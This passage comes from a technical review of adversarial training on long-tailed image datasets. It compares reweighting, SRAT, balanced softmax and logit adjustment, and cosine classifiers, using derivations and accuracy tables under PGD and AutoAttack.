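common error = Φ( −m − ln(K/ρ)/(2m) )        rare error = Φ( −m + ln(K/ρ)/(2m) )
```

When the classes are less well separated, the error gap between the rare and common classes without reweighting is larger (Theorem 3.1), and raising ρ from 1 to K, the best value for a balanced test set, increases the common class's error more (Theorem 3.2). Wang and colleagues prove this only for "large enough" K, but with the correct threshold both theorems hold for every K above 1. With a = ln K/(2m), the gap in Theorem 3.1 is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −m − a and −m + a. As m grows, this interval narrows and moves away from zero, so the probability falls. The increase in Theorem 3.2 is the probability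 of the left half of the interval, and it falls for the same reason.

The definition of separability also needs correcting. Wang and colleagues use η/σ², which changes when all inputs are multiplied by a constant, although the overlap between the classes does not. For example, a distribution with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1 has a separability of 10, and one with η = 2 and σ = 1 has a separability of only 2, yet the classes overlap less in the second. The theorems are correct if separability is defined as η/σ. The two definitions rank distributions the same way when η is the same for both, which is the case the published proof treats.

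In the corrected formulas, the harm from reweighting depends strongly on separation. The table uses K = 100, the ratio in the cat and horse experiment.

| m | Common class, ρ = 1 | Rare class, ρ = 1 | Both classes, ρ = 100 | Cost to the common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 80.2% | 97.7% | 2 points |
| 1 | 100.0% | 9.6% | 84.1% | 16 points |
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 59.9% | 40 points |

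The last row resembles the clean results for cats and horses, and 50% on both classes under attack would correspond to m = 0. In terms of the model, the network could barely distinguish attacked test images of the two classes. Scarcity, which the model leaves out, is an obvious possible explanation, since the network had only 50 horses to learn from. Ordinary training gave better results with the same 50 horses, so scarcity would have to be more harmful under adversarial training.

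An attack with budget ε supports the diagnosis, because it replaces η with η − ε and so reduces m. Dobriban and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to reweight. They show that for two balanced Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust to perturbations of limited total length, but when the classes are imbalanced, no classifier is best at both. Setting ρ = K recreates the balanced case and removes the conflict.

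Their results for three classes are less encouraging. In one example, the classes lie along a line with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, and a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the most accurate classifier. They also find that a small change in the problem can abruptly change the optimal robust classifier. Class weights act like class shares, so a small change in a weight could determine whether a classifier ever predicts a given class.

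These results all depend on Gaussian tails. For the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* proves that robustness reduces the accuracy gap between the classes if their centres are far enough apart. If the imbalance is severe enough, the ordinary and robust classifiers both assign every input to the majority class. The paper's experiment on cats and dogs looked more like this second case, since the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the rare class was already close to 0% at imbalance ratios of 5 and 10.

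### Reweighting with ten classes

Reweighting looks almost useless in the cat and horse experiment, but Wang and colleagues' ten-class results are better. The next table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD for effective-number weights applied from the start of training, with the change from unweighted adversarial training in brackets.

| Training set | Five largest classes | Five smallest classes | All classes |
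|---|---|---|---|
| Step, IR 10 | 40.5% (−19.2) | 42.2% (+27.9) | 41.3% (+4.4) |
| Step, IR 100 | 40.8% (−18.3) | 10.3% (+8.7) | 25.6% (−4.8) |
| Long-tailed, IR 10 | 40.4% (−8.7) | 41.7% (+14.9) | 41.0% (+3.1) |
| Long-tailed, IR 100 | 31.5% (−16.2) | 26.5% (+20.4) | 29.0% (+2.1) |

Reweighting raised the average in three of the four cases. The exception was the step version with an IR of 100, where the five small classes have 250 images in total, compared with about 890 in the long-tailed version at the same ratio. The large classes lost nearly the same amount in both step versions, but the small classes gained 27.9 points with 500 images each and only 8.7 with 50 each. The number of images in the small classes seems to matter as much as the trade-off between large and small classes.

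Combining the weights with focal loss made the results more erratic. Focal loss multiplies the loss on an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class (*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, 2026). With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighted focal loss scored 33.56% under PGD on the small classes of the long-tailed set with an IR of 100, the best result of any method there. On the step version with the same ratio, it scored 0% on the small classes, and its overall clean accuracy was 15.44%.

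Reweighting had little effect on SVHN, the house-number dataset. In the step version with an imbalance ratio of 100, PGD accuracy on the small classes rose from 5.03% to 5.32%, and the average was essentially unchanged. A network that separates its training images almost completely would behave this way, but Wang and colleagues do not check whether theirs separates them.

### SRAT

If poor separation makes reweighting expensive, a method that separates the classes better should make it cheaper. Wang and colleagues designed Separable Reweighted Adversarial Training (SRAT) on this reasoning. It adds a second term to the weighted loss:

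```
loss_i = w_i · L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) + λ · L_sep(i)

L_sep(i) = − average over p in P(i) of  log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_(a≠i) exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ]
```

Here z is the feature vector of an attacked image, P(i) is the set of other images of the same class, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply L_sep responds to differences in similarity. The denominator sums over all other images, of any class. Minimizing L_sep makes an image's features similar to those of its own class and dissimilar to those of other classes. L_sep adapts supervised contrastive learning, which normally compares two randomly altered copies of each image. SRAT compares adversarial examples instead.

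The term has fewer same-class images to compare for rare classes. In the step version with an IR of 100, a random batch of 128 images contains on average 0.25 images of any given small class. If the term compares images one batch at a time, as the published algorithm implies, it will usually have no other image of the same class to pull a rare image towards, but it will still push the rare image and images of other classes apart.

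SRAT also delays the weights, giving every image weight 1 for the first 160 of 200 epochs and applying the effective-number weights when the learning rate falls. The fairest comparison for SRAT is therefore delayed weighting without the separation term. The following results are for an IR of 100. LDAM, the loss of Cao and colleagues, uses a larger margin for rarer classes.

| Method | Step: PGD, all | Step: PGD, five smallest | Long-tailed: PGD, all | Long-tailed: PGD, five smallest |
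|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, delayed weights | 28.31% | 3.35% | 26.97% | 10.57% |
| Cross-entropy, SRAT | 30.02% | 11.72% | 29.68% | 25.42% |
| LDAM, delayed weights | 31.37% | 16.25% | 31.66% | 22.11% |
| LDAM, SRAT | 33.51% | 18.89% | 34.22% | 32.55% |

The separation term improved every figure in the table, but much of the gain with cross-entropy only recovered accuracy lost by delaying the weights. On the long-tailed set, applying weights from the start gave robust accuracy of 29.0% overall and 26.5% on the small classes, about the same as SRAT with cross-entropy. SRAT had higher clean accuracy there, at 64.93% compared with 57.49%. On the step version, SRAT with cross-entropy still had slightly lower average PGD accuracy than unweighted training, which reached 30.39%.

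The gains are smaller in easier settings and on other data. At an IR of 10, adding the separation term to LDAM raised average PGD accuracy by about 0.4 points on both versions of CIFAR-10. On the step version of SVHN with an IR of 100, it raised clean accuracy from 63.78% to 71.56% but left PGD accuracy at about 33.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that LDAM already separates the features to some extent and that the two terms may interfere with each other.

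The SRAT ablations address the original diagnosis more directly. On the step version with an IR of 100, raising the weight of the small classes from 10 to 200 increased clean accuracy for all three variants of SRAT (cross-entropy, focal loss and LDAM). Robust accuracy hardly changed with LDAM and fell slightly with the other two. The sharp trade-off seen with cats and horses had gone, as the separation theory predicts. A weight of about 78, given by the effective-number formula, worked satisfactorily, as did 100. Results were not very sensitive to λ, though a value as large as 8 could hurt. None of these ablations tests the separation term with equal class weights, so they do not show how much it would achieve alone.

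All the robustness figures for SRAT come from 20-step PGD on a ResNet-18. Without AutoAttack results, it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold under a stronger attack.

### Resampling and reweighting in the survey by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues included both techniques in their comparison of methods for long-tailed data, and their evidence is less favourable. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50 for 80 epochs, using a five-step PGD attack at 8/255 and batches of 64. They evaluated every method at the last epoch. Some methods changed the whole of training, others fine-tuned only the final layer, and the rest corrected the predictions of a finished network. When a method changed the loss, the main comparison used the new loss to update the network and ordinary cross-entropy to generate the attack. They chose the best hyperparameters for each method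 from a coarse search.

Their AutoAttack column uses only the first two of the ensemble's four attacks. They found that the other two added few adversarial examples, so the difference from the full ensemble should be small.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 34.18 |
| Class-balanced resampling | 58.62% | 25.06% | 24.25% | 34.37 |
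| Reweighting | 64.33% | 34.53% | 29.01% | 35.32 |

Resampling lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.90 points. Almost all of the loss came from clean accuracy, since the gap in the last column hardly changed. Resampling probably does the damage while the network is learning its features. When Wu and colleagues trained normally and then retrained only the final layer with resampling for one epoch, clean accuracy rose to 70.88% and AutoAttack accuracy to 28.59%.

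Overfitting to the repeated images is a likely cause. Yue and colleagues later confirmed that adversarial training on long-tailed data suffers from robust overfitting, in which test robustness falls late in training while training robustness still rises. Evaluating only the last epoch puts any method that worsens this overfitting at a disadvantage.

Reweighting improved PGD accuracy by 5.23 points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.86. Wu and colleagues show that PGD, unlike AutoAttack, becomes weaker when a method stretches or compresses the logits, which may have happened here. The method was weighted focal loss with β = 0.9999 and γ = 2, not weighted cross-entropy, according to their list of hyperparameters. Focal loss reduces the incentive to make confident predictions, which would tend to compress the logits.

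The gain of 0.86 points is also small compared with the effect of other training choices. In a supplementary experiment with batches of 128, standard adversarial training scored 26.78% under AutoAttack and reweighting scored 27.77%, a similar gain, but doubling the batch size had lowered the baseline by 1.37 points. Wu and colleagues report averages over all classes for this comparison, so reweighting could have helped rare classes more and hurt others, as in the ten-class experiments of Wang and colleagues.

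### Weights based on measured robustness

All these weights depend on class size, which is an imperfect guide to how much help a class needs. Zhao and colleagues instead update the weights during training using the network's errors. At intervals they attack a subset of the training images and record, for each class, how far its robust accuracy falls below the mean and how often attacked images are assigned to another class. They set the class weights from these measurements, smoothed over time because results for tail classes are noisy. A medium-sized class can therefore receive more weight than a rare one if the network classifies its attacked images less accurately.

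The scheme also uses these measurements to set a separate coefficient for each class, which controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. A single coefficient for all classes would either sacrifice clean accuracy on easy classes or give hard ones too little protection. However, the scheme measures robustness on training images, so if the network has memorized the few images of a rare class, that class may appear robust and receive less weight than it needs.

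## Balanced softmax and logit adjustment

Reweighting corrects for class frequency by multiplying the loss on each image. Another way to correct for it is to add a constant to each logit, either during training or at prediction, which takes almost no extra computation. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of existing long-tail methods, no other method scored higher than this one on clean images or under AutoAttack.

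### From Bayes' rule to a loss function

A network trained with cross-entropy learns the probability of each class given an image, assuming that classes appear in the proportions of the training set. On a balanced test set those proportions are wrong. Suppose that class j has n_j of the N training images and that all C classes have equal shares of the test set. Bayes' rule then gives

```
training:   p_train(j|x) = p(x|j) · (n_j / N) / p_train(x)
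test:       p_test(j|x)  = p(x|j) · (1 / C)   / p_test(x)
```

In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) assume that p(x|j), the distribution of images within class j, is the same in the training and test sets. For a given image, the other terms are the same for every class, so p_train(j|x) is proportional to n_j · p_test(j|x).

The test probabilities are the ones that matter, so Ren and colleagues let the ordinary softmax of the logits z represent them. The matching training probabilities are then n_j·exp(z_j), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Training images follow the training proportions, so these are the probabilities to fit to their labels:

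```
loss = −log [ n_y · exp(z_y) / Σ_i n_i · exp(z_i) ]
```

This is balanced softmax. After training, the class sizes drop out and the prediction is simply the class with the largest z.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) arrived at the same loss in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, with a strength τ and a second version that leaves training alone. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), a competition entry, gives both versions and notes that either will do in practice. With b_i = τ·log n_i, they are

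```
during training:     loss = −log [ exp(z_y + b_y) / Σ_i exp(z_i + b_i) ],   predict argmax_i z_i
at prediction time:  loss = ordinary cross-entropy,                         predict argmax_i (z_i − b_i)
```

Some papers use class shares instead of class sizes. This makes no difference, because it changes every logit by the same constant.

The signs differ because a network trained with cross-entropy builds class frequency into its logits, and the prediction-time version subtracts it. The training-time version adds the offsets in the loss, so the network doesn't need to learn them. Applying both corrections at full strength would therefore correct for class frequency twice.

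The meaning of τ follows from the same reasoning. If training with offsets succeeds perfectly, z_i + τ·log n_i equals log p(x|i) + log n_i, up to a constant that all classes share, and so

```
z_i = log p(x|i) + (1 − τ) · log n_i
```

At τ = 0 the frequent classes keep their full advantage, at τ = 1 they have none, and above 1 the advantage shifts to the rare classes. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) describes τ as a trade-off between error on balanced data and error on skewed data.

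According to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), Menon and colleagues proved that logit adjustment is Fisher consistent for the average per-class error. The theorem, which concerns clean images, means that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, logit adjustment leads to the classifier with the lowest possible error on a balanced test set.

### A two-class example

If a network gives the same logit to a common class with 5,000 training images and a rare class with 100, the cross-entropy loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whichever class is correct. Balanced softmax gives a loss of −ln(5,000/5,100) = 0.02 for an image of the common class and −ln(100/5,100) = 3.93 for an image of the rare class. To bring the rare image's loss down to 0.69, the rare class's logit must exceed the common class's by ln 50, or 3.91.

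| Lead of the correct logit | Cross-entropy, either class | Balanced softmax, common class | Balanced softmax, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.91 | 3.93 | 0.69 | 7.82 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.69 |
| 7.82 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Each balanced softmax column is the cross-entropy column shifted by one row, up for the common class and down for the rare one. The loss therefore acts like a margin that is positive for rare classes and negative for common ones. For an image of the common class, the correct logit can be 3.91 below the rare class's logit and the loss is still only 0.69. Wu and colleagues suspect that this negative margin weakens what the network learns about the common classes, and RoBal adds a second margin to compensate.

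When the logits are equal, the cross-entropy gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 0.5 for both images. With balanced softmax, the magnitude is 0.02 for the common image and 0.98 for the rare one, a ratio of 50. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) notes more generally that when two examples have equal logits, the one from the tail class gets the larger gradient.

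The prediction-time version moves the threshold instead. A network trained with cross-entropy on these two classes normally predicts "rare" when it gives the rare class a probability above 50%. After the subtraction, that probability only needs to exceed 1/51, or about 2%. If the unadjusted network gives an image a 10% probability of being in the rare class, the adjusted probability is 85%.

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a generalisation of the correction that replaces the training proportions with any desired test proportions. Without retraining, an operator who expects mostly common classes can subtract the logarithms of the training proportions from the logits and add those of the expected proportions.

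### Four places in the adversarial loop

Adversarial training uses a loss twice, first to generate the attack and then to update the weights. The logit offsets can go into either loss, into both, or only into the final prediction.

Offsets in the attack change its direction. Wu and colleagues write the gradient that PGD follows, in terms of the network's features, as

```
Σ over i ≠ y of  p_i · (W_i − W_y)
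```

where W_i is the final layer's weight vector for class i and p_i is the predicted probability. The attack moves the image towards the other classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that an image of a truck has equal logits for "car" and "ship", which have 3,237 and 154 training images at an IR of 50. An attack on plain cross-entropy gives the two directions the same weight. With the offsets, the car direction counts 21 times as much, so attacks on rare classes aim mainly at frequent ones.

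Wu and colleagues compared three placements with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, using batches of 128:

| Where the offsets go | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.29% | 28.14% | 26.78% |
| Attack only | 64.09% | 27.27% | 27.31% |
| Outer loss only | 71.33% | 29.25% | 27.82% |
| Both | 73.00% | 29.67% | 28.28% |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from using the offsets in the outer loss. When they are used only in the attack, nothing corrects the weight update, and the offsets add to the logits' existing bias toward frequent classes. Using the offsets in both places scored 0.46 points higher under AutoAttack than using them only in the outer loss, but this difference is too small to show which is better. The outer loss alone might still be the better choice, because its attack works on the same logits that an attacker faces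 at test time.

Their main comparison used batches of 64 and put the offsets in the outer loss, with τ = 1. It also included the version that applies the offsets at prediction time.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 34.18 |
| Offsets in the outer loss | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% | 43.91 |
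| Offsets at prediction | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% | 43.80 |

The offsets in the outer loss raise clean accuracy by 12.13 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.40. The remaining 9.73 points are boundary error, so most of the additional images the network classifies correctly must lie within 8/255 of a decision boundary, where the attack can reach them. Logit adjustment moves the boundary to treat classes more evenly, but it does not make the features near the boundary more robust.

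The two versions score almost the same, which is expected because the final layer of an ordinary classifier already has a trainable constant for each class. Adding log n_i to a logit is equivalent to starting that constant log n_i higher and subtracting log n_i at the end. If both the outer loss and the attack include the offsets, training is therefore identical to plain adversarial training with different starting constants, followed by the prediction-time correction. The two versions can still differ under weight decay, which pulls the constants towards different values, or when only the outer loss includes the offsets, because the attacks then differ. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) states the corresponding equivalence for ordinary training by gradient descent.

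The prediction-time version needs no retraining and, on these figures, provides nearly all of the benefit of balanced softmax, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

### How strong the correction should be

Bayes' rule gives τ = 1, but Ren and colleagues also derive a loss with τ = 1/4 from a bound on test error. In the bound, each class contributes a term proportional to 1/(γ_j·√n_j), where γ_j is the class's margin. If the margins must add up to a fixed total, the sum of these terms is smallest when γ_j is proportional to n_j^(−1/4). The resulting loss uses n_j^(1/4) in place of n_j, so the rare logit in the two-class example would need a lead of only 0.98. In their experiments, however, τ = 1 worked best, and they suggest that the bound may not be tight.

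Yue and colleagues combined standard adversarial training with balanced softmax, which they call AT-BSL, and varied τ from 0 (plain adversarial training) to 20. On CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy under AutoAttack depended strongly on τ and peaked at τ = 1. Accuracy was less sensitive to τ on CIFAR-100-LT, probably partly because the imbalance is milder. Each unit of τ changes the gap in logit adjustment between the largest and smallest classes by 3.91 at CIFAR-10-LT's IR of 50, but by only 2.30 at CIFAR-100-LT's IR of 10.

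The peak at τ = 1 agrees with the Bayesian derivation, at least for the average over all classes. A larger τ might still improve results for the smallest class while worsening them for the others.

In their main experiments Yue and colleagues kept τ = 1. They report AutoAttack accuracy both at the epoch with the best PGD accuracy and at the last epoch:

| Dataset and network | Standard, best epoch | AT-BSL, best epoch | Standard, last epoch | AT-BSL, last epoch |
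|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | 25.76% | 31.78% | 24.23% | 26.97% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 27.07% | 32.80% | 24.94% | 26.45% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | 13.62% | 15.97% | 13.10% | 14.41% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 15.60% | 18.04% | 15.08% | 15.76% |

Balanced softmax helps in every row, but by the last epoch its gain has shrunk to between about a quarter and just over half of its earlier size. Wu and colleagues evaluated only the last epoch, which may be why their gain on CIFAR-10-LT was 2.40 points rather than 5 or 6. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, which has larger images and 200 classes, the gain at the best epoch was only 0.46 points, from 11.37% to 11.83%.

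The correction did not slow training. In a separate test by Yue and colleagues, an epoch took 21.36 seconds with standard adversarial training and 21.00 with AT-BSL, and both used the same amount of memory. In the same test, AT-BSL had about the same AutoAttack accuracy as the full RoBal method.

### Does the derivation hold under attack?

The derivation holds only if p(x|j) is the same in training and testing. In adversarial training, x is an attacked image, and the attack depends on the network, so every weight update changes the attacked images and therefore p(x|j).

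In the two-class Gaussian model of Cho and colleagues, the best attack does not depend on the classifier's threshold, so the attacked classes have fixed distributions. Subtracting ln r from the log-odds therefore moves the threshold back to zero, which is best for a balanced test set.

With more than two classes, the attacker can choose which wrong class to aim for, and the choice depends on the offsets. If a network trained on attacked images estimates their class probabilities correctly, subtracting log n_i at prediction time would give the right answer for those images. But the subtraction also changes the logits the attacker faces, so the attacker will produce different images. At best, the derivation holds approximately at a stable point, where the network fits the attacks against itself and test attacks resemble training attacks. It does not guarantee that training reaches such a point.

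The logits must also represent the training probabilities accurately. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* points out that exact agreement is unattainable in practice, but that the network must at least be calibrated. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. For adversarial training, the network would need to be calibrated on attacked images.

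If the condition fails, class sizes may be the wrong quantity to subtract. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead uses the network's effective prior, the average probability it assigns to each class. In ordinary training, adding this correction to existing methods improved a dozen results on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 by 0.22 to 1.67 points. Most of those methods did not previously use logit adjustment, so the gains do not isolate the effect of replacing class sizes with the effective prior.

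The scarcity of tail images is a more serious problem. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) observes that even if the true p(x|j) is the same in training and testing, a few tail images represent it poorly, and test images of tail classes remain widely spread in the network's feature space. Bayes' rule does not help estimate p(x|j) from so few images, and adversarial perturbations make estimating it harder.

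### What remains on the smallest class

Cho and colleagues tested AT-BSL on the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50. The table's averages for the other nine classes are derived from the overall figures.

| Method and epoch | Clean, smallest class | PGD, smallest class | Clean, other nine | PGD, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best | 12.7% | 1.0% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| AT-BSL, best | 63.2% | 22.0% | 69.0% | 37.4% |
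| Standard, last | 20.8% | 2.2% | 60.3% | 29.7% |
| AT-BSL, last | 50.1% | 8.7% | 69.5% | 31.7% |

At the best epoch, balanced softmax raises clean accuracy on the smallest class, trucks, from 12.7% to 63.2%, within six points of the other classes. The class still has only 100 training images, so this is strong evidence that bias caused most of the gap in clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD rises from 1.0% to 22.0% but remains 15.4 points below the other classes. The attack overturns about two thirds of the correct predictions on trucks and fewer than half on the other classes. Class difficulty is unlikely to explain this difference, since trucks are not among the hardest classes to defend on balanced data.

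By the last epoch, the smallest class has lost 60% of its PGD accuracy, falling to 8.7%, while the other nine have lost 15% of theirs. This may be because the network memorises the smallest class's 100 images. The offset raises the common class's logit by at most 3.91 relative to the rare class's, but on a memorised image the rare class's logit can exceed the common class's by far more than that. The image's loss is then close to zero despite the offset, so balanced softmax no longer does much to improve the class. Whatever the cause, a paper that reports AT-BSL only at the best epoch leaves out most of the damage to rare classes.

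The results for CIFAR-100-LT also point to scarcity. Cho and colleagues trained AT-BSL at four imbalance ratios and measured PGD accuracy on the ten smallest classes, again at the best epoch:

| Imbalance ratio | Images in the smallest class | PGD, ten smallest classes | PGD, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 18.2% | 21.53% |
| 10 | 50 | 12.4% | 18.04% |
| 20 | 25 | 10.4% | 15.51% |
| 50 | 10 | 4.2% | 13.80% |

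Tail accuracy is about 85% of overall accuracy at an IR of 5 but only 30% at an IR of 50. If classes differed only in frequency, a complete correction would make the tail as accurate as the rest at every ratio. The drop must therefore come from something the offsets do not correct, and the obvious candidate is the number of tail images.

Balanced softmax may also leave some bias. At an IR of 10, plain adversarial training on the resampled set reached 14.1% on the tail, compared with 12.4% for AT-BSL on the full set. Cho and colleagues conclude that balanced softmax is not enough for tail robustness. Training on the resampled set gave a lower overall score, 14.94% against 18.04%, because resampling discards many head images.

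### Balanced softmax in ordinary training since 2020

In ordinary long-tailed recognition, balanced softmax is now a baseline for newer methods to beat. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) test how much a network trained with balanced softmax improves when they freeze its features and retrain only the final layer. The second stage keeps the balanced softmax loss but samples all classes equally often. The table gives the clean accuracy of networks trained without adversarial training, at an IR of 100, averaged over three runs. In CIFAR-100-LT, "few" classes have at most 20 training images and "many" classes have more than 100.

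| Method | CIFAR-100-LT, all | CIFAR-100-LT, many | CIFAR-100-LT, few | CIFAR-10-LT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.33% | 65.89% | 9.86% | 71.25% |
| Balanced softmax | 40.73% | 61.85% | 19.91% | 75.65% |
| Balanced softmax, final layer retrained | 41.07% | 57.16% | 25.06% | 77.82% |

Balanced softmax doubled accuracy on the rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, and retraining the final layer with the features frozen added another five points. In all eight combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio, retraining raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 4.5 to 14 points. Overall accuracy rose in seven of the eight and fell on ImageNet-LT. Because the features did not change, the final layer must still have been poorly fitted to the rare classes after the first stage of training.

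The result is surprising because Ren and colleagues warned in 2020 that combining balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling can over-correct and worsen performance. In the two-class example, once the correct class has a large lead for both images, the rare image's gradient is 2,500 times that of the common one. Natural sampling draws 50 times as many images from the common class, which reduces the ratio between the classes to 50, but with balanced sampling it stays at 2,500. Ren and colleagues therefore learned the sampling rates instead of fixing them, mainly for datasets as extreme as LVIS, where the largest class is 26,148 times the size of the smallest.

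The two findings are compatible if a little over-correction helps. When classes overlap, balanced softmax with balanced sampling has its optimum at z_i = log p(x|i) − log n_i, the same as τ = 2 with natural sampling. Terven and colleagues start from a network trained with τ = 1 and retrain it only briefly, so it probably ends up between τ = 1 and τ = 2. The drop in accuracy on frequent classes, from 61.85% to 57.16%, fits this interpretation. A control with a larger τ and no retraining would test it directly.

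Retraining the final layer has been less successful under attack. When Wu and colleagues retrained it with either resampling or reweighting after standard adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 29%. Subtracting log n_i from the logits of a network trained in the same way gave 30.45%. They did not try retraining the final layer of a network trained with balanced softmax from the start, the setting in which Terven and colleagues found their gains.

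## Normalised classifiers and class-dependent margins

Logit adjustment changes one constant offset per class. A logit also depends on the lengths of the feature vector and the class's weight vector, and on the angle between them, and long-tailed training distorts these too. RoBal (Wu et al., 2021) removes the effect of the lengths, adds margins to the angles and keeps the class-frequency offsets. In later tests, the offsets alone often did about as well as the full method.

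### The parts of a logit

The final layer of a network multiplies an image's feature vector f by a weight vector W_i for each class i and adds a bias b_i. In terms of the vectors' lengths and the angle θ_i between them,

```
z_i = W_i · f + b_i = |W_i| · |f| · cos θ_i + b_i
```

The angle between f and W_i measures how well the image matches class i. The length of W_i scales that match for every image, while |f| is the same for every class. Suppose an image matches two classes equally well, with cosines of 0.5, and its feature vector has length 10. If the two weight vectors have lengths 1.0 and 0.7, the logits before the biases are 5 and 3.5, so the classifier favours the class with the longer weight vector.

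The longer vector usually belongs to the more frequent class. Wu and colleagues found that weight vectors get roughly shorter from head to tail, as others had already seen in long-tailed networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss suggests why. Each training image changes W_i by a multiple of

```
(1 − p_i) · f     if the image belongs to class i
    − p_i · f     if it does not
```

where p_i is the predicted probability of class i. On CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, the vector for aeroplanes receives 5,000 updates of the first kind per epoch and the vector for trucks only 100. Updates of the second kind are small once the network rarely predicts "truck". Meanwhile weight decay shrinks all the vectors a little at every step, so the truck vector stays short. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, describe the same tendency in terms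 of the loss: when one of two classes is much more common, a longer vector for that class lowers the total loss.

### Feature length under attack

An attacker cannot change the weight vectors but can change the feature length |f|. Pang and colleagues point out that without biases, changing |f| alone does not affect the prediction, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number. With biases, it can. Suppose that each unit of feature length adds 0.4 to the truck logit and 0.5 to the car logit, and that a correction for class frequency gives trucks a bias of 2. At length 10, the logits are 6 for "truck" and 5 for "car". At length 25, they are 12 and 12.5, so the prediction changes from "truck" to "car" even though the angles are the same.

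Wu and colleagues compared the feature lengths of correctly classified images before and after an attack. Successful attacks tended to lengthen the features more than failed ones did, and they conclude that adversarial examples fool the network through feature length. The evidence is only a correlation, since an attack that raises another class's logit by changing the angle may also lengthen the features.

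For a network without biases, Pang and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that an attack is less efficient when it changes the length of the feature vector. Normalising the features directs the training attack at the angle, so the attack needs fewer steps to find a useful adversarial example. It also stops easy images from dominating the weight updates through ever longer feature vectors. Despite their disagreement about how length affects an attack, both accounts support removing it.

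### The cosine classifier

A cosine classifier uses only the angle:

```
z_i = s · cos θ_i
```

The constant s is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes and s = 1, the softmax could give the correct class a probability of at most about 45%, even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were −1. RoBal uses s = 10. It also divides each weight vector by its length plus a small constant, 1/32 or 1/16, so very short vectors keep a slight disadvantage.

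Pang and colleagues introduced the cosine classifier to adversarial training on balanced data, together with a uniform margin subtracted from the correct class's cosine during training. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.97% to 59.36%. The gain was smaller under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, where accuracy rose from 51.23% to 54.45%, and it was half a point under an attack on the features. Adding the classifier to TRADES raised PGD accuracy by 5.5 points but did not raise accuracy under FAB. PGD tends to overestimate the robustness of cosine classifiers because their logits give it weaker gradients, so AutoAttack results are more informative here.

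Wu and colleagues tested these final layers on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, and the cosine classifier alone did not help. The last column is AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly the share of correct predictions that survive the attack.

| Final layer | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 45% |
| Linear, larger margins for rarer classes | 63.24% | 29.81% | 28.70% | 45% |
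| Cosine | 56.59% | 29.38% | 27.23% | 48% |
| Cosine, uniform margin of 0.2 | 58.47% | 31.73% | 28.45% | 49% |

The cosine classifier lowered clean accuracy by 5.74 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.92, so the gap between them narrowed from 34.18 points to 29.36. The classifier has been recommended for this smaller gap, even though both accuracies fell. The share of clean accuracy that survived the attack did rise slightly, which is weak evidence in the classifier's favour.

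Normalisation does not remove the bias towards frequent classes. With a uniform margin, Wu and colleagues still saw accuracy fall clearly towards the tail classes, which they attribute to the wider scatter of tail features. RoBal therefore adds terms that depend on class size.

### RoBal's margins

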